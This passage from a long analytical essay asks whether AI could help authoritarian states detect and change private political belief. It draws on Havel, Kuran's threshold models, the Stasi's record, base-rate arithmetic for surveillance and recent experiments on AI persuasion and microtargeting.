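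Havel argues that the poster still shows the greengrocer's superiors, and any informer who passes, that he will do as he is told. Together with thousands of similar slogans, it also reminds people what everyone else is doing and what they had better do themselves. A woman who walks by without reading it may have hung a slogan in her own office corridor an hour earlier. Neither she nor the greengrocer cares what the slogans say, but by displaying them, each makes it a little harder for the other to stop. Havel writes that people need not believe the official claims, but they "must behave as though they did".

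In Havel's account, the doctrine still matters because it makes obedience less humiliating. The greengrocer would be ashamed to display a sign saying that he was afraid and therefore obedient, but he can display one calling on workers to unite and ask what could be wrong with that. Havel thinks high officials use the ideology as the same kind of excuse, and that it also gives them a common language and an orderly way to pass power from one leader to the next. The ideology can serve these purposes long after people have stopped believing in it.

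In Syria the official claims were too absurd to serve as an excuse. The political scientist Lisa Wedeen argues in *Ambiguities after Asad* (2000) that the regime of Hafiz al-Assad, who ruled from 1970 to 2000, spent scarce money on a personality cult full of transparently phony praise because it wanted obedience and did not need belief. Citizens had to act "as if" they revered the president, and the sillier the performance, the more clearly it showed that the regime could make most people obey. Wedeen's earlier article *Acting “As If”* (1998) recounts a story about a visiting officer who ordered soldiers to describe their dreams of the night before. One said he had climbed a ladder of fire to kiss the leader's image in the sky. Another said he had watched the leader crush the sun and light the earth with his own face. A third, who said he had seen his mother as a prostitute in the officer's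 bedroom, was beaten and discharged.

Wedeen heard the story from a friend of the third soldier, so it may have been embellished, but it illustrates her argument. Nobody can check a dream, so the officer and the soldiers in the line learned only who would play along, not what the men thought. Wedeen adds that jokes about the cult made people less isolated in their disbelief, because people laughing together could tell that none of them believed. Yet they still complied, and she thinks that knowing everyone obeyed unwillingly may even have strengthened the cult.

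The regime's violence makes it hard to tell how much the posters and slogans achieved by themselves. The cult spread from the ruling party into everyday life after the regime crushed the Muslim Brotherhood in Hama in 1982. Wedeen reports that imprisonment and torture declined in the 1990s as the cult partly replaced them as a means of control, but by then everyone knew how violent the regime could be.

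If Havel and Wedeen are right, a state may have little use for an AI that produces sincere believers, since it can get obedience with less effort. But the way the regimes they described ended suggests that obedience without belief may not hold in a crisis. Communist rule in Czechoslovakia collapsed within weeks in late 1989. The Assad regime survived a civil war with foreign help, but it fell in December 2024 to a rebel offensive that lasted less than two weeks, and much of its army did not fight.

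### When people join the opposition

The economist Timur Kuran (1989) offers an explanation for such sudden endings in *Sparks and prairie fires*. He distinguishes a person's private preference, how they would vote in a secret ballot, from their public preference, the position they take openly. Preference falsification means expressing a public preference that differs from the private one.

In Kuran's model, a government and an opposition compete for support, and everyone outside their leaderships has to side publicly with one or the other. Each person's private preference is a number *x* between 0, complete agreement with the government, and 1, complete agreement with the opposition. People choose a side based on reputation and integrity. Reputation means the rewards and punishments that other people hand out, which favor a side more as it gains supporters. Integrity matters because people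 find it unpleasant to profess a view they don't hold, especially one far from their own. They ignore whether a revolution would improve their lives, since one person's choice hardly affects whether it happens.

Let *S* be the share of society that a person expects to side with the opposition. The person joins the opposition when

*F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*) > *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)

*F* is the reputational benefit of siding with the opposition, *f* is the reputational benefit of siding with the government, and *N* is the value of being true to oneself. As *S* grows, the left side rises and the right side falls. A person's threshold is the value of *S* at which they switch. The more someone dislikes the government, the smaller the crowd they need before they join it. Kuran also gives people different weights, so that a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote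 district.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) used an imaginary crowd of 100 to show that the result depends on how the thresholds are distributed. The table illustrates this with ten people. Each person's threshold is the number of others who must already be protesting before that person joins.

| | Thresholds of the ten people | Number who end up protesting |
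|---|---|---|
| Crowd A | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 10 |
| Crowd B | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9 | 1 |

In crowd A, the person with threshold 0 starts protesting alone. The person with threshold 1 then joins, those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all ten are protesting. Crowd B is the same except that the person with threshold 1 now waits for two others, which raises the average threshold from 4.5 to 4.6. The first person still protests, but everyone else needs to see at least two people protesting, so nobody follows.

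Havel expected a greengrocer who took down the slogan to have a large effect. The man would lose his post, part of his pay and his holiday in Bulgaria, and his children might lose their chance of higher education, but he would have shown everyone that refusal was possible. In Granovetter's terms, his refusal spreads only if somebody nearby has a threshold of one, meaning that they will refuse once one other person has. Czechoslovakia's communist government lasted another eleven years after Havel wrote the essay.

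Small differences can matter just as much when the thresholds aren't chosen by hand. Suppose 100 people's thresholds for joining a protest follow a bell curve with an average of 25. With a standard deviation of 12.2, the protest stops at about six people, but with a slightly larger one, nearly everyone joins.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give a reason to think that real countries are less erratic than this. People sometimes act out of turn, perhaps because they are angry that day or misjudge the size of the crowd. In a group of ten, this may never happen when it is needed to keep others joining, but in a very large group somebody is likely to do it. Outcomes then depend more on how strongly people want change, so private opinion matters more to a ruler of millions than the ten-person example suggests.

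### Why such regimes look stable

Under Kuran's assumptions, a regime can have unanimous public support while a large minority privately rejects it. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population fully shares the opposition's aims but nobody joins it, so the country looks the same as one in which everyone is content. Everyone stays loyal because they expect everyone else to, and the expectation proves correct. But if people came to believe that more than 15 per cent were about to join the opposition, the whole population would end up changing sides.

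Growing discontent can prepare this situation, but in the model a revolution also needs something to change people's expectations or the rewards and punishments they face. Kuran traces the French and Iranian revolutions largely to governments that had relaxed their repression, which made opposition less dangerous and easier to see. Afterwards, observers find plenty of grievances and conclude that the outcome was inevitable, although hardly anyone had predicted it. A CIA study of September 1977 judged the Shah of Iran's position to be very secure, and he left the country 16 months later. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution from exile, told close associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would manage to suppress the unrest.

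This evidence has a weakness, as Kuran partly recognises, because after a revolution it is prudent to exaggerate how early one turned against the old order. When the Shah created a new party four years before the revolution, most politically important Iranians rushed to join, and according to later accounts many resented having to. But some of them may have been contented members who changed their minds in 1978. Thresholds are also invisible until people act on them, so the theory explains why a collapse is surprising but can't be used to predict when the next one will happen.

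Kuran also assumes that people have a definite private preference, which they hide. Many of Alexei Yurchak's late-Soviet citizens don't fit this description, since they neither took the official wording seriously nor secretly opposed the system. They would have compromised little of their integrity by supporting either side, and could switch easily once others did. An authority looking for concealed opponents would find nothing suspicious about them.

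So a state can survive for a long time because people expect each other to comply, but anything that changes this expectation puts the state in danger. Sincere belief gives the state some protection. Kuran notes that the people who most preferred the Shah stayed loyal longest, some of them at great risk after he had fallen. If an AI moved people's private preferences towards the government, it would raise their thresholds for joining the opposition, so they would join only after a larger crowd had gathered. To know whether this was working, the rulers would need a way to distinguish belief from compliance.

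### Displays of loyalty and a study app

Communist parties placed people inside other organisations to oversee belief. Aligica (2022), in *The Ideological Commissar and the Institutionalization of Indoctrination*, describes how the political commissar, an official who taught and supervised soldiers, became a model for factories, schools, universities and hospitals. These ideological workers operated alongside the party organisation and political police informers. Aligica draws on the economist Peter Bernholz, who distinguishes regimes still forcing their doctrine on the population from "mature ideocracies", where people have accepted it and mass terror is no longer necessary. A country where people complied without believing, like Havel's greengrocer, would look very much like a mature ideocracy, and the commissar in each workplace would have good reason to report that people there had accepted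 the doctrine.

Rulers can also demand displays of loyalty and watch who takes part. The political scientists Charles Crabtree, Holger Kern and David Siegel treat extravagant flattery as a screening device, meaning a task that some kinds of people find harder than others do. Repeating an obvious lie about the leader is painful for an honest sceptic, but a true admirer hardly minds. The test is less useful to the leader because cynics hardly mind either. *Unscrupulous Flattery* (2020), a blog post about their model, explains that if the rewards are large enough, opportunists copy the loyal. The old praise then loses its value, and everyone has to flatter more extravagantly to stand out.

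Crabtree, Kern and Siegel reply that a dictator may want some of the cynics, because someone who will say anything may also be willing to torture. Under certain conditions, levels of flattery can separate people who are both loyal and unscrupulous from opportunists. The blog post questions how far this applied to Stalin, who already knew from the leading Bolsheviks' conduct how ruthless they were. The model also covers only people close to the leader, and most citizens will never be considered for a position.

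China's Xuexi Qiangguo is a phone app that collects displays of loyalty from ordinary people. The Communist Party's propaganda department launched it in January 2019, and state media reported more than 100 million registered users within a few months. The name means roughly "study to make the country strong", and its first half is also a pun on "study Xi", after the party leader Xi Jinping. Users earn points by reading articles, watching videos and taking quizzes. Some employers ranked their staff by points or asked for screenshots of their scores. Programmers soon wrote scripts that opened the articles and played the videos automatically.

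A high score may therefore come from a believer, a careerist or an automated script. It is harder to pass the quizzes by leaving the phone running, but they test knowledge of the doctrine, and a well-read dissident could get full marks. The app measures willingness to comply quite well. It also reminds every employee daily that their colleagues are complying, much as the greengrocer's poster did.

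### What the Stasi knew

East Germany's Ministry for State Security, the Stasi, tried to find out what people did when they thought nobody was looking. In 1989 it had about 91,000 full-time employees for a population of 16.4 million, or one for every 180 people. Common estimates put its unofficial informers at another 170,000 to 190,000, though some historians think this is too high. The informers reported on their friends and colleagues, while Stasi officers opened letters and tapped telephones. The Stasi left behind about 111 kilometres of files.

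On 1 June 1989 the Stasi reported that East Germany's opposition consisted of roughly 160 groups with about 2,500 people, including a hard core of around 60. On 9 October, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. The June report may have been quite accurate about the activists, who were willing to protest openly even when few others did. But the Stasi could not count the people who would march once thousands of others did. Many of them could not have told an informer that they would march, because they had never been in that situation.

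The Stasi's reports that summer did describe widespread discontent, even among party members. At the end of August, its minister, Erich Mielke, asked his commanders whether another uprising like that of June 1953 was about to break out. A colonel assured him that it was not, because they were there to prevent one. In October, the main problem became the size of the protest rather than a lack of information. The security forces in Leipzig had prepared to break up only a smaller demonstration, and they withdrew.

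The Stasi helped to prevent another national uprising for 36 years, and during most of that time it could keep known opponents isolated. But it did not stop the loss of belief, and may have added to it. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, 2021) compared areas with many informers to areas with few, and found that heavier spying left people with less trust in each other and in institutions even after reunification.

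### Inferring views with AI

The Stasi had to pay or pressure people to read each letter, but a language model can read all of them and may notice things a human reader would miss. Petter Törnberg (2025), in *Large Language Models Outperform Expert Coders and Supervised Classifiers*, had models identify a politician's party from a single Twitter message, in 11 countries. GPT-4, a model from 2023, did better than human experts and older programs built for the task. It was right about 93 per cent of the time for American politicians. It could also interpret unexplained hints and references in the messages.

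Politicians' views are easy to infer because they want people to know them. In *Beyond Memorization*, Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) tested models on ordinary Reddit users. The models inferred personal details such as where people lived, their income and their sex from remarks about other matters, with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In one example, a model can infer that a writer lives in Melbourne from a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn", a driving manoeuvre typical of the city. The researchers also simulated a chatbot that draws out such facts through friendly conversation, without asking for them directly.

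Political views can be inferred from data that contain no argument. *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel, 2013) describes a method that used only the pages people had "liked" on Facebook. Given one Democrat and one Republican, the method could tell which was which 85 per cent of the time.

Today's models are much more capable than any of these and would probably do better. But all three results come from places where people can say what they think. The researchers knew the right answers because politicians belong to parties and Facebook users had filled in their profiles. To train or check a detector of hidden doubt, an authority would need to know what a sample of frightened people really believed, which is what it is trying to find out. It could use known dissidents as examples, but a model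 trained on them would learn to recognise people who speak up and might be little help in identifying a loyal-sounding official who has stopped believing.

### A worked example of false alarms

Suppose an authority obtains a good test of belief and applies it to 10 million people, of whom 1 per cent are doubters. The test catches 90 per cent of the doubters and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else.

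| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubters | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Everyone else | 495,000 | 9,405,000 | 9,900,000 |
| Total | 585,000 | 9,415,000 | 10,000,000 |

The test flags 585,000 people, and only about 15 per cent of them are doubters. False alarms outnumber the doubters it catches because 5 per cent of a very large group is many more people than 90 per cent of a small one. If the authority set a stricter standard that cut the false alarm rate to 1 per cent but caught only 60 per cent of the doubters, the test would flag 159,000 people, of whom 38 per cent would be doubters. It would also miss 40,000 doubters instead of 10,000.

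Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call this choice the autocrat's calibration dilemma. If the standard for flagging people is low, the state punishes innocent people, who learn that obedience doesn't keep them safe, but raising it lets real opponents through. Active dissidents are even rarer than the doubters in the example. If one citizen in 10,000 is a real threat, a system that is 99 per cent accurate will be wrong about 99 of every 100 people it flags. Officers can check each case by hand, but then the system loses the speed that made it attractive.

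Anastasopoulos and Lian go too far in concluding that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. If the error rate among innocent people fell from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million, false alarms would almost disappear, even in a search for such rare people. But Anastasopoulos and Lian have good reason to doubt that anybody's political intentions are that predictable.

Their argument is also mainly about finding dissidents, while an authority worried about ideological drift is looking for doubt, which is more common. If 30 per cent of the population were doubters, the same test would flag about 3 million people, and nearly nine in ten of them would be doubters. The authority could hardly arrest so many, but it could have an AI talk to them. A false alarm would then do little harm, because a loyal citizen would at worst have an unnecessary conversation. The base-rate problem is therefore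 much more serious for a state that punishes doubt than for one that only tries to talk people out of it.

### What surveillance has achieved so far

There is good evidence that digital surveillance helps governments control what people do. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, the political scientist Xu Xu (2021) argues that rulers who can't identify their opponents have to keep the whole population reasonably happy, and that surveillance lets them single out the radicals instead. He compared Chinese counties that acquired digital surveillance systems at different times, and found that with surveillance, arrests of activists and spending on public security went up, while the provision of public goods went down.

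Martin Beraja and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied facial recognition in China. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and it seems to have curbed protests. Weather that usually favours protests led to fewer of them in places that had bought more of the technology. The companies that won these contracts later developed more new products for both the state and private customers.

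Neither study measured belief. Facial recognition cameras can deter people from entering a square without revealing what they think of the government, and activists have usually made their views known already. Xu's result suggests that surveillance could even weaken commitment. Many older East Germans had accepted their government because their lives had improved under it, and a state that uses surveillance to save money on public services gives people less reason to accept it on those grounds.

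Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI is useful for identifying known individuals, but they doubt that it can sort through millions of people about whom the state has no specific information, partly because of the officials who run it. Local governments have a reason to suppress warnings when Beijing demands stability and to inflate them when it demands vigilance. Companies that sell the systems overstate how reliable they are. The rulers then receive precise-looking numbers that reflect what their subordinates thought would please them.

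Officials can misuse a system even if it works. In 2022, when depositors planned to travel to Henan province to protest over a banking scandal, local officials reportedly turned their pandemic health codes red to stop them. This may have kept some protesters away, but it also showed the public that officials could change the codes for political reasons. Later that year, people in several cities protested against the pandemic controls, holding up blank sheets of paper so that there were no forbidden words to detect. The government soon dropped most of the controls and also detained some of the protesters.

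### Learning to hide

Citizens learn to avoid whatever the authority watches for. Anastasopoulos and Lian mention coded language, private chats and leaving one's phone at home. They describe this as a version of Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Punishment speeds up this learning because it gives people a strong reason to find out which behavior exposed others.

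In the worked example, the damage would be hard to see. The authority could estimate the overall share of doubters well by allowing for the expected false alarms and misses, as long as the error rates stayed the same. But if people learned to hide their doubts after some arrests, and the test caught 45 per cent of doubters instead of 90, it would flag 540,000 people instead of 585,000. An authority that still trusted the old error rates would conclude that only about 47,000 doubters were left, when there were still 100,000. If it had introduced a persuasion campaign in the meantime, it would probably credit the campaign with the apparent fall.

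But AI can use evidence that people don't think to disguise, or can't disguise for long. Few could control every purchase, pause and search for years, and a person who is careful about politics may not realise that their taste in music reveals something about their beliefs. Private conversations with a chatbot could reveal even more. People ask chatbots about their marriages and their fears, and someone who would never criticise the party in front of a colleague may ask a chatbot whether the official history is true. Keeping up a false personality in every conversation would be exhausting.

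This is convincing when people don't know they are being watched, but much less so when they do. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects dropped immediately after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013, and then kept declining, even though reading the articles was legal. The effect would presumably be larger in a state that punished people for what they looked up. A wary chatbot user also wouldn't have to fake a personality. They could use the chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets and avoid politics, and their silence would look like that of the many people who are not interested.

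An authority could try to keep its monitoring secret and never punish the doubters it found. But it would have to keep this up for decades, and the officials who could see the list of doubters might, like those in Henan, use it for other purposes. Even gentle persuasion could reveal the monitoring. If people keep receiving friendly explanations of a policy the day after they question it, some of them will talk to each other and could work out that they are being monitored.

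Drift is easier to measure without identifying the doubters. In a list experiment, researchers ask people how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. Half of the participants, chosen at random, get the same list with one sensitive statement added. If the average answer is 2.0 for the shorter list and 2.6 for the longer one, about 60 per cent agree with the sensitive statement, though no individual has admitted to it. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick, 2024) reports that more than 90 per cent of people in China supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in list experiments. Even that may be too high if some participants distrusted the method. A government could track drift this way for years without learning whom to persuade or arrest, but people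 would keep answering honestly only if they believed it wasn't trying to find out.

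## How far AI conversation and tailored messages move opinions

An authority that knew exactly who doubted its ideology would still have to change their minds. Premise 3 is that AI could do this, or could stop other people from starting to doubt. Researchers have tested AI persuasion in randomised experiments with roughly 100,000 people. In many of these, a conversation of about ten minutes moved the average opinion on a policy by around 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100. That is a large shift for such a short conversation, but people change their minds about a policy much more easily than about a creed.

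### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* describes four experiments in which 6,923 people, not counting the human persuaders, took part in 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British adults rated their agreement with one of ten policy stances from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for 14 minutes, with a partner who argued for the stance, and rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

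Some of the human persuaders were highly skilled. The researchers held a tournament among 1,154 members of the public and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 persuasive conversations in their careers, and 56 competitive debaters. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose which policies to argue about and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best performers in each group could win up to £1,000.

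| Persuader | Average effect (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI held to human length and speed | about 9.7 |
| AI without these limits | 13 to 14 |

No individual human persuader had a larger estimated effect than the AI's average. The AI also won over more opponents. Among people who initially disagreed with the stance, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of these people might have changed their answers anyway, so the gap between the AI and human figures matters more than the 48 per cent.

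Coaching hardly helped the debaters. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them, see which of their own conversations had worked, and look up what the AI would have written at any stage. Afterwards they made more factual claims, but they gained only about a point, which could have been due to chance.

Limiting the AI's length and speed made much more difference. It normally wrote 294 words per message and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In the second experiment, the researchers held some of the AI conversations to roughly the debaters' length and speed, and the AI's advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it was about as persuasive as a champion debater. East Germany's youth league had only its functionaries, but an authority with AI could give every citizen a conversation partner that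 argues as well as a champion debater and writes much faster.

### Claims, accurate and inaccurate

The researchers think the AI was more persuasive because it fitted more information into each conversation. They used an automated fact-checker to count checkable claims, such as a figure for hospital waiting times. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the AI limited to human length made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in how persuasive the groups were.

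The experiment gives strong evidence that length and speed matter, because it assigned the limits to conversations at random. It is less certain that the claims themselves persuade people, since nobody varied the number of claims while keeping the length fixed. The number of claims did predict persuasion better than the number of words did, but there are several possible reasons for this. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person, or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

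Inaccurate claims persuaded about as well as accurate ones. People whose partners made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to say that the partner had "lied or made things up", and false claims were as closely linked as true ones to people feeling that they had learned a lot. This would help an authority that has few true facts to support its doctrine. But the participants had only a few minutes and no strong reason to check anything, whereas people who hear for years that the shops are full will eventually check that claim against their own experience.

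### Model size, training and instructions

More powerful AI would presumably persuade better, though it's unclear by how much. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models of very different sizes on nearly 77,000 British adults, across 707 political issues. Each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points to its persuasive effect. If that trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times as much as the largest in the study would gain only about 3 points.

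How developers finished a model's training could matter more than its size. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, released about seven months apart and thought to be equally large, differed by 3.5 points in persuasive effect. The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Training them to copy the most successful earlier conversations produced no clear gain. Adding a second model that predicted how far each possible reply would shift the listener's opinion worked better. The chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one with the best prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of openly available models and made one small enough for a laptop as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

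An authoritarian state would have trouble copying this method, because the predicting model learned from people's own reports of their opinions, and people who fear the state would not report theirs honestly. A system trained on their answers would get better at producing replies that people pretend to agree with, and the state might not notice that they were pretending.

The researchers also told the models to use one of eight approaches, including telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values and asking sympathetic questions. Telling the AI to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told only to be as persuasive as it could. GPT-4o moved opinions 41 per cent further in conversation than with a 200-word written message. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found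 no clear advantage for interactive messages on controversial American issues, but the British researchers used a very large sample and found a similar gap with a second model.

The most persuasive models and instructions tended to produce more false claims. About 81 per cent of all claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 78 to 62 per cent when it was told to use information. The errors probably came from making so many claims. One model was no more persuasive when Hackenburg and colleagues told it to make things up.

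They estimated that an AI combining the best model, training and instructions would move the average opinion by about 16 points, and by 26 points among people who initially disagreed. These effects are large, but they don't suggest that AI can make people believe anything. The newer experiments against debaters used several later models and found shifts of 13 to 14 points, not far above the 12 points that the most persuasive model achieved in 2025. The comparison is rough because the issues and procedures differed, but AI improved greatly at other tasks in the meantime, and there is no sign of a similar jump in persuasion.

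### Voters, donors and petition signers

People's support for a politician can be much harder to move than their view of a policy. In *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin and colleagues (2025) had voters talk to an AI that argued for one of the two leading candidates in a national election. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). In the American part of the study, more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI about Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). Their preferences moved by 2 or 3 points out of 100 towards the candidate the AI supported.

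That is still several times the effect of a typical campaign advertisement, and the AI did better with people who had opposed its candidate. According to Science in Poland, the model supporting Harris moved likely Trump voters by 3.9 points, and the effect in Canada was nearly three times the American one. The largest effect, more than 10 points, was among about 500 people who discussed a proposal in Massachusetts to legalise psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American.

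One explanation for these differences is that Americans had been hearing about Trump for years, so the AI could tell them little that was new, while many Massachusetts voters had probably never thought about psychedelics. Another is that supporting Trump or Harris had become part of people's identity. The study can't separate the two explanations, but both suggest that an authority would struggle to convert people who reject its ideology. People who grew up under an official ideology have heard its arguments many times, and those who reject it may feel as strongly as American partisans do.

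Ideological commitment also has to guide what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing meant leaving the survey for another website, entering a name and email address, and agreeing to receive messages from the organisation. A conversation with an AI raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

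The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and type of conversation, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18. Providing information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures. It still raised signing by 16 points, compared with 24 for a mixture of all the strategies.

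This doesn't prove that attitudes and actions are unrelated. With only eight strategies, the correlation would have had to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, and all eight produced fairly similar numbers of signatures. But attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from existing supporters.

AI may therefore be more useful for getting sympathisers to act than for making them believe more strongly. An AI that talked lapsed Irish Catholics into going to Mass, for example, would help the Church even if it changed nobody's beliefs. But going every week takes far more effort than signing a petition. A government that used AI to collect signatures would also have evidence only of outward compliance.

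The fourth experiment in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* tested whether conversation could persuade people to give up a small amount of money. After talking to either an AI or a canvasser, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence. The AI had instructions to explain what a donation would achieve, so information can move people to act when it concerns the action itself. But giving up 21 pence is a much smaller sacrifice than a church or party asks of its members.

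### What tailoring adds

All these conversations adapt to the listener to some extent, because the AI answers what the person has just said. Tailoring goes further by choosing or writing a message to fit what is known about the recipient, such as their age, politics or personality. Tailoring is the obvious way for an authority to use its records on people, and much of the fear of AI propaganda is about it.

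Tailoring helps only if different people respond best to different messages. If one message moves everybody by 6 points and another moves everybody by 4, the authority does best by sending everyone the first, and it gains nothing from knowing who farms and who lives in a city. But suppose the first message moves farmers by 8 points and city-dwellers by 2, and the second does the reverse. Sending each group the message that works better on it would then move everybody by 8, while sending everyone the same message would move the average by only 5 if the groups were equally large.

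For most people, tailoring a political message to the reader doesn't seem to make it more persuasive. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write short messages for individual readers, using up to nine facts about each. The tailored messages moved opinions by 4.8 points on average, and the best general message moved them by 6.2. That difference could have been chance, so the experiment found no detectable gain from tailoring. On sanctions against China, the general message was clearly better, by almost 5 points. Using nine facts worked no better than using one.

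One possible reason is that GPT-4's messages followed the stereotypes of each group too closely, so a message written for the average Democrat may irritate an individual Democrat. Inaccurate data about readers could make tailoring even less effective. When the researchers gave GPT-4 false information about the reader, its messages on supporting NATO hardly changed opinions, while those based on correct information moved them by 5.6 points. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts warn against reading their result as proof that tailoring can't work, because they had tested only one model with one way of instructing it. They expected later experiments to find some advantage.

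The much larger *Levers* study did find an effect of personalization, but a tiny one. The study tested giving the AI each person's initial opinion and their explanation of it, and also training models on these together with nine facts about the person, such as age, gender and politics. Personalization added 0.4 points on average, and no method added more than 1. It seems the AI could get most of the information it needed from the conversation.

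The best-known result in favour of tailoring has since become weaker. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people hold short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. In some debates the opponent knew six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts increased the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent by 81 per cent, compared with a human without them. That increase is smaller than it sounds. It would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 64 per cent, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

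The effect of tailoring is the difference between GPT-4 with the facts and GPT-4 without them. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that this difference was also statistically significant, but in September 2026 they published an *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) to fix a calculation error. The facts appear to have raised the odds by 49 per cent, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight reduction to more than a doubling. Tailoring could still have a real and fairly large benefit, but this result isn't good evidence of one.

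The design may also have favoured tailoring. The researchers limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences at each stage, so it could not make many claims. Without personal facts it did no better than a human, much like the AI that later had to write at a debater's length. Knowing something about the listener might matter more when a message can hold little information, as in a slogan or a short video.

Tailoring to personality may work better than tailoring to age or party. Matz and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, found that messages ChatGPT had tailored to people's psychological traits were more effective in marketing, politics and health. But the outcomes included how persuasive people thought the messages were, and people's assessment of an AI need not match its effect on their attitudes or behaviour (*Sensed but Not Told*, 2026).

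An authority that has monitored someone for years might have far more than six or nine facts about them. It could know that they began to doubt when the state closed their mother's hospital, which friend they listen to, and that they are usually more receptive on Sunday evenings. Nobody has tested persuasion with records like these. The closest evidence comes from *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people discussed relationship problems with an AI for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version of the AI had access to the earlier conversations, another had a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third had no information about the user.

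In this experiment, the AI gave advice and had no doctrine to promote. Most of the effects of personalisation were too small to detect. People felt closer to the AI and found it more competent as the days passed, but this happened just as much when it had no information about them. At first, people were less willing to take advice from the personalised versions. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may find it intrusive when an AI has information about them before they have got to know it. That can't be the whole explanation, because the version with a memory had nothing stored on the first day. They acknowledge that the different instructions given to the personalised versions may have caused the difference.

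A few results suggested that memory could help a persuader. Over the five days, the number of personal details people revealed grew faster with the version that remembered them, and they may have been more willing to accept its plausible suggestions. By the end, participants overall were more comfortable asking a chatbot for advice than asking a friend or an expert. An authority might gain more from being the first place people go with a problem than from knowing exactly how to phrase an argument. But these results come from only five days of advice and may not hold for a system with a lifetime of records.

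### From single policies to a creed

Nearly all these participants were paid volunteers in democracies. They agreed to talk to the AI, could speak freely, and usually discussed one policy that did not affect their job or marriage. A creed is a whole system of beliefs, and someone who leaves it may lose friends, family and a career. An AI's ability to move opinions on housing policy by 10 points is therefore weak evidence that it could move someone's religious beliefs as much.

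Conspiracy theories are a closer match, because many people hold them firmly and use them to explain how the world works. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published a trial in which GPT-4 argued with believers for three rounds. *Which AI doctor would you like to see?*, an article on medical chatbots that summarises the trial, reports that belief fell even among the most committed. The effect doesn't seem to depend on whether people think they are talking to an AI. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) found that the method also worked when people took the AI for a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, concluded that it works despite people seeing it as AI.

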